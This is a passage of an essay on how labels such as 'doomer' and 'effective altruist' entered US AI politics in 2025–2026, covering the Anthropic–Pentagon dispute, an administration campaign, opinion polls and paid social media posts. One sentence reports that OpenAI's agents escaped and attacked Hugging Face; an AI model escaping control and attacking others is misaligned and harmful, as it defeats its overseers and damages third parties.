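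Seymour and Lovely's remaining disagreement is mostly about what deserves attention. Seymour fears that talk of extinction distracts opponents and regulators from low wages, fraud and the resources that data centres use. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready.

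In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Reading headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The warnings might still distract legislators and charitable donors, who, unlike people answering a survey, have to divide limited time and money among problems.

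## What the labels have done to the debate and to policy

In 2023 people called each other "decels" and "doomers" mostly on podcasts and social media. By 2026 senior American officials were using similar labels, most often "effective altruist", against a particular company.

### "Propaganda money" and the Pentagon

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, claimed that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. According to Fortune (2025), his evidence was that 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for the change in American opinion.

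The money may have had some effect, but this comparison doesn't show it. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which published the same two figures, also reported that 40 per cent of people in Canada, 36 per cent in the Netherlands and 80 per cent in Indonesia were positive about AI. If donors explained Americans' pessimism, they would also have to have persuaded the Dutch but not the Indonesians.

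The effective altruism label became part of a government dispute in February 2026. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to drop these limits, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Lazarus (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research, accused Dario Amodei of having a "God complex" and argued that no private company should dictate the military's options. Hegseth mocked the company's philosophy as "defective altruism".

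The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* makes the fullest case for using the label here. It argues that effective altruists believe they can calculate what is right and so feel entitled to overrule an elected government. On this view, the military already answers to courts and Congress, and a supplier that adds its own rules is claiming an authority nobody gave it.

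The question of who should decide how an army uses AI is serious, but it would be the same if Anthropic had refused for purely commercial reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly sided with Anthropic, which suggests that people didn't have to belong to a particular movement to object. The Dossier took his support as a sign that effective altruists had overrun the whole industry. If a rival's support counts as proof that the network exists, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against that claim.

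The Dossier offers better evidence on Anthropic's conduct. Shortly before the dispute, the company had loosened its safety policy because of competition, and it had accepted investment from Qatar and other Gulf states. These facts are relevant to whether Anthropic applies its principles consistently, and a reader can weigh them without knowing about effective altruism.

Nobody in this dispute was arguing about growth or even extinction. One might have expected Bayeslord, the e/acc co-founder who feared a "panopticon", to welcome a limit on mass surveillance.

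### September 2026

The larger campaign followed a summer of bad news about AI. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed with him. Shares in chip companies fell sharply.

On Monday 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that AI would not be taking over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Futrelle (2026) recounts in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that Trump described online a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. *AI je novou frontou kulturní války*, in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, notes that he also used the language of treason.

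The Pentagon then gave the supposed conspiracy a name when the account of its chief technology officer, Michael, posted a picture of Trump with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". On 15 September, Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" wanted regulations that would harm American competitiveness. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes all three attacks. A second Pentagon post said the new frontier of AI belonged to Americans, not doomers.

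The following week a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruists had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that they put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp refer to the movement's work on animal welfare. The memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people behind the network.

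The campaign came from the president, the Pentagon's technology office, Sacks, and an adviser outside the government. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes an administration casting effective altruists as the enemy. Sympathetic media helped. The New York Post ran a story about Amodei's ties to the movement, and a Breitbart columnist had already written in May that effective altruists were using fear to win "globalist" control of AI.

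### Why effective altruism replaced "decel"

Neither "decel" nor "degrowth" appears in the attacks that these articles quote. Trump came closest to the comparison with degrowth in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). He wrote that the people warning about AI and opposing data centres were "the same people" who had warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. This claim is weak because the warnings he was answering came mostly from the heads of AI companies, and few organisations have signed up to both causes.

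"Decel" and "degrowther" describe what a person wants, and they fit Amodei badly, since he expects AI to cure most diseases and was preparing his company for a record stock-market listing. The new label, "effective altruist", refers to a person's associates and funders, so an opponent can apply it even to someone who builds AI for a living. The contrast with "Americanism" also changed the subject from progress to loyalty. One source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation".

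The administration still wanted to protect growth. On 19 September Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry". In Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, an official explained the industry's appeal by comparing investments. A big car company might promise $5 billion or $10 billion, while AI companies can spend many times more, and many in the administration credit them with almost all of the country's economic growth. The accusation that a slowdown would have *the same effects* as degrowth therefore survived, although nobody used the word "degrowth".

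Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the campaign as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before it turned into law. The administration feared that the US would lose ground to China and that the stock market, which AI shares had lifted, would fall. The midterm elections were also approaching, and Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target. None of this shows that Trump was insincere, because a politician can have an interest in high share prices and also believe that robots won't take over.

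### Did the campaign change what people think?

Forlini suggests that the campaign may have backfired, because hostility to AI seemed to grow after it began. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Public First interviewed the poll's 2,064 respondents between 13 and 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and many of them must have answered before the Pentagon posted anything. The poll is therefore closer to a measure of opinion at the start of the campaign than of the campaign's results.

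In April 2023, 46 per cent of Americans polled by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the figure was 43 per cent. Accelerationists were denouncing "decels" more loudly than ever that week, but the three-point drop is small, and most of the public had probably never heard the word.

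By September 2026 liberals were much more worried than conservatives, a difference the average does not show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while concern among conservatives had gone from 45 to 44 per cent.

One way to estimate the effect of political messages is to subtract one group's change from the other's. Liberals moved up 19 points and conservatives down one, a difference of 20. If AI incidents and insiders' warnings had affected both groups equally, political messages would account for all 20 points. That assumption is doubtful, because some liberals may have grown more worried out of distrust of Trump or the billionaires around him. The comparison also covers three years, so a campaign that began in mid-September can explain very little of the difference.

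Opinion abroad helps to separate the campaign's effect from that of the events around it. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), on the Ukrainian site Irtafax, reports that Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, and that across all six countries between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same week of warnings. People in these countries had heard about the escaped agents and Amodei's essay, but few are likely to have cared about a slogan on Americanism. If worry rose there too, the incidents and warnings explain it better than a backlash against the Pentagon does.

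Some American opinions hardly moved. An Ipsos poll published in March, cited by the philosopher Peter Singer, found that 66 per cent of adults wanted AI development to slow down. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so the small drop means nothing, but a successful campaign should have produced a larger one.

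Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found little change between March and the end of September, when 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the September poll, 73 per cent were also at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. An escaped agent may make people think about catastrophe without changing their opinion of the chatbot they use at work.

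Later polls show how far the parties now differ. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 18 to 21 September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In that survey, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction.

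| Opinion | When | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| The same question (YouGov) | September 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (The Blaze) | 13–15 September 2026 | 72% of Harris voters | 61% of Trump voters | 11 |
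| The risks of AI are "very serious" (YouGov) | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Los Angeles Times) | October 2026 | About 75% of Democrats | About 50% of Republicans | About 25 |
| High risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH) | October 2026 | 40% of Democrats | 24% of Republicans | 16 |

The questions differ, so the rows can't show whether the gap widened during the campaign. They do suggest that opinion on AI risk is becoming one of the opinions that ideological sorting bundles together. But the sorting is far from complete. Among Trump's own voters in the Politico poll, 44 per cent wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI and 40 per cent wanted it to continue. After three weeks of the campaign, about half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast, and 67 per cent of all adults disapproved of Trump's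 handling of AI.

The argument about China seems to have persuaded more people than the claim that AI risk is a "hoax". Nearly half of Trump's voters told Public First that the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. People can hold that view and still accept that the danger is real.

Few respondents treated caution as a choice against growth. Most told the Associated Press that growing the economy was highly important, and about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, which would make most Americans "decels" in the broadest use of the term.

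### What experiments on other labels have found

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a single word, because researchers show different words to otherwise similar people. Psychologists have run such experiments on labels in other disputes.

In 2016 Michael Wood tested whether people believe a claim less when it is called a "conspiracy theory". Some participants read a news article that used the phrase to describe claims about a fictional political scandal, while others read the same claims described as "corruption allegations". The two groups believed the claims about equally. The label may not matter to people who already distrust politicians, and the same could be true of "hoax".

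Labels may have more effect when they are attached to a person. In 2013 Nadia Bashir and colleagues gave people an article about climate change and varied the description of its writer. Readers were less willing to change their own behaviour when the writer seemed a typical environmental activist who organised rallies than when the writer used milder methods such as fundraising, partly because they didn't want to resemble the typical activist. The memo's author presumably mentioned shrimp to put readers off in the same way.

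In experiments that Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party was said to support it, even when its contents contradicted their usual views. They denied that the party's position had influenced them.

If these results apply to AI, the campaign's most effective message was probably that Trump's supporters don't worry about AI, and the "effective altruism" label mattered less. The Pentagon also had to create a stereotype of effective altruists, because most Americans had none, and Forlini wonders whether the attacks might give the movement its biggest platform yet. But all three experiments measured reactions to one short text, whereas a political campaign can repeat a label for months.

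### Paid posts and the midterms

Companies and investors had been spreading labels too. Leading the Future, a political spending group that wants light regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It says executives from OpenAI, Palantir, Perplexity and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz support it.

Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, connect the group to a set of disguised social media accounts. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after an affiliate called Build American AI filed its founding documents. It posted ordinary jokes until October, then switched to attacking people who worry about AI. Its regular opponent, "Jonathan Doomer", claimed to have quit his job to warn the world and started posting about AI on the day of that switch. The coincidence suggests one operator may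 have run both accounts. If so, the doomer in these arguments was invented, and the operator could make him look as foolish as they liked.

Build American AI also paid ordinary influencers. According to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, which summarises an investigation by Wired, marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. In one suggested script, a parent worried that China would get their children's data. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding the campaign. The denials and the group's list of supporters may both be accurate, because an executive can give money even if the company doesn't.

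The industry had a bad election despite all this spending and Musk's even larger contributions to Republicans. Democrats took control of Congress (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), and voters backed nearly all the local limits on data centres.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the spending didn't work. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, so a Democratic victory wasn't automatically a defeat for the group. Groups like this also improve their record by backing candidates who would have won without them. A fair test would take only close races in which AI was a major issue and compare them with similar races where the industry didn't spend money.

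### What happened to policy

The labels seem to have followed the administration's decisions more than caused them. Trump banned Anthropic's products after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. In September he rejected a slowdown, and a day later Michael blamed effective altruism for the idea. The label gave supporters a reason to approve of what Trump had already decided.

Labels like these can have larger effects over time. Type Investigations (2026) and MIT Technology Review spent nine months tracing the "censorship-industrial complex", a theory that officials, researchers and technology companies secretly cooperate to silence conservatives. They analysed more than 100,000 social media posts and followed the idea from the far-right fringe into a wide range of the second Trump administration's actions. Sacks's label "Doomer Industrial Complex" follows the same pattern. If it spreads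 in the same way, it could shape decisions about grants, contracts and investigations even though it has not won over the public.

So far the administration has been less consistent than its slogans. Trump met technology leaders at the White House in September and said they had signed a "constitution" for policing themselves, which is inconsistent with calling AI risk a hoax. His tone softened further in early November, when Reuters reported him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

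The voters may not have caused this change, since the first of these remarks came around the time of the election and he may equally have been responding to months of AI incidents. He also gave up very little. He stopped describing the danger as imaginary but still opposed most of the laws that people worried about it want.

Legislators didn't abandon the issue either. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum on AI in Washington that Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon both headlined on the day Michael spoke to Fox News. Forlini mentions some people who fear that the attacks will break up this common ground. The risk is greatest for Republicans, who now have to contradict their own president to agree with Sanders.

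### Distance and silence

People at Anthropic had been moving away from the effective altruism label well before the campaign. In 2025 Daniela Amodei said, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also denied being a member of the movement.

These denials may be honest, since effective altruism has no membership list and people's views change. But Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that paid for AI safety work. This makes the label hard to respond to, because acknowledging the connection confirms the accusation, while playing it down makes people look as if they have something to hide.

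Amodei already had less access to the president because White House officials thought he was odd. Months before the memo, members of Anthropic's team asked about a meeting with Trump. The officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird", one of them told Curi and Caputo.

Self-censorship is much harder to observe, because nobody counts what people decide not to say. The most visible advocates kept speaking out. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the letter on slowing down, and in late November Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked for more than he had in the first. But these people are unusually secure. A junior researcher who hopes for a government job, or a Republican congressional aide who worries about AI, has more to lose from the label, and their silence would be harder to notice.

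Some other company heads, including Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, are instead trying to change the mood by promoting AI's benefits to ordinary people. Trump asked his followers to choose a new name for the technology from options such as "Superior Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence".

### The labels that advocates use in return

AI safety advocates and their allies also use loaded words. "Accelerationist" is the fairest, because e/acc's founders chose it for themselves. It becomes less accurate when writers apply it to anyone who opposes a particular rule. Futrelle writes of Trump's "AI accelerationism", but Trump imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

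"Pro-extinction" is a far harsher label. Émile Torres uses a version of it for people who would welcome machines that replace humanity, and it reasonably describes someone who shares Richard Sutton's view. But it is unfair to people who want humans to flourish and think the danger is small, who seem to be much more numerous. Calling them pro-extinction is the same mistake as calling Amodei a degrowther, because it treats a disagreement about what will happen as one about what people want.

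A campaign that calls itself "pro-human" makes a milder version of the charge by implying that its opponents aren't. The label "AI risk denier" draws on the contempt that many people feel for climate deniers. Singer makes that comparison more carefully in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, arguing that Trump has put his own judgement above that of recognised experts on both climate and AI. Singer also fears that making AI safety a partisan weapon will prevent the international cooperation it needs. The analogy helps explain how an issue becomes partisan, but it is less useful for judging the danger of AI, because climate scientists agree with one another far more than AI researchers do.

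### When a label exposes something real

The best defence of labels is that voters deserve to know who is behind an argument. Effective altruists have funded a large part of AI safety research, so people who give the same warning may share a donor. If a dozen organisations seem to reach the same conclusion independently but all depend on one foundation, a reader should give their agreement less weight. Critics outside Trump's circle make similar complaints. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

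Journalists have established some of these connections by ordinary reporting, as the Washington Examiner did in its article on the origins of Humans First. A conservative deciding whether to join would want to know about those origins, but they don't show that the group is wrong about AI.

A label stops informing people when it casts general suspicion on someone instead of identifying a specific connection. The White House memo mentioned abortion, veganism and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried without directly linking them to Amodei. It presented Singer as the movement's philosophical guide and repeated some of his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects. But Singer says he has never been an AI doomer and has often complained that effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction.

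The label "effective altruist" also misleads people who associate it only with AI doom, because many effective altruists have other priorities. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, 61 per cent would have put the movement's resources into reducing present suffering among people and animals, while 35 per cent preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer thinks concern about AI has grown a good deal since.

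The money also went to more than one side of the debate. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, whose executives now include supporters of Leading the Future. Funding ties show who had the money to work on AI, but they are a poor guide to what those people later believed.

Anyone who defends labels on these grounds should accept the same scrutiny. Sacks founded a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, which is as relevant to his opinion of regulation as a foundation grant is to a researcher's. One of the Instagram posts in Build American AI's campaign was originally marked as an advertisement but didn't reveal who had paid for it. After Wired's report, The Insider found that someone had edited the post to name Build American AI as a partner. That disclosure lets readers consider the funding when they judge the post's argument about American jobs, without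 anyone having to label its author.
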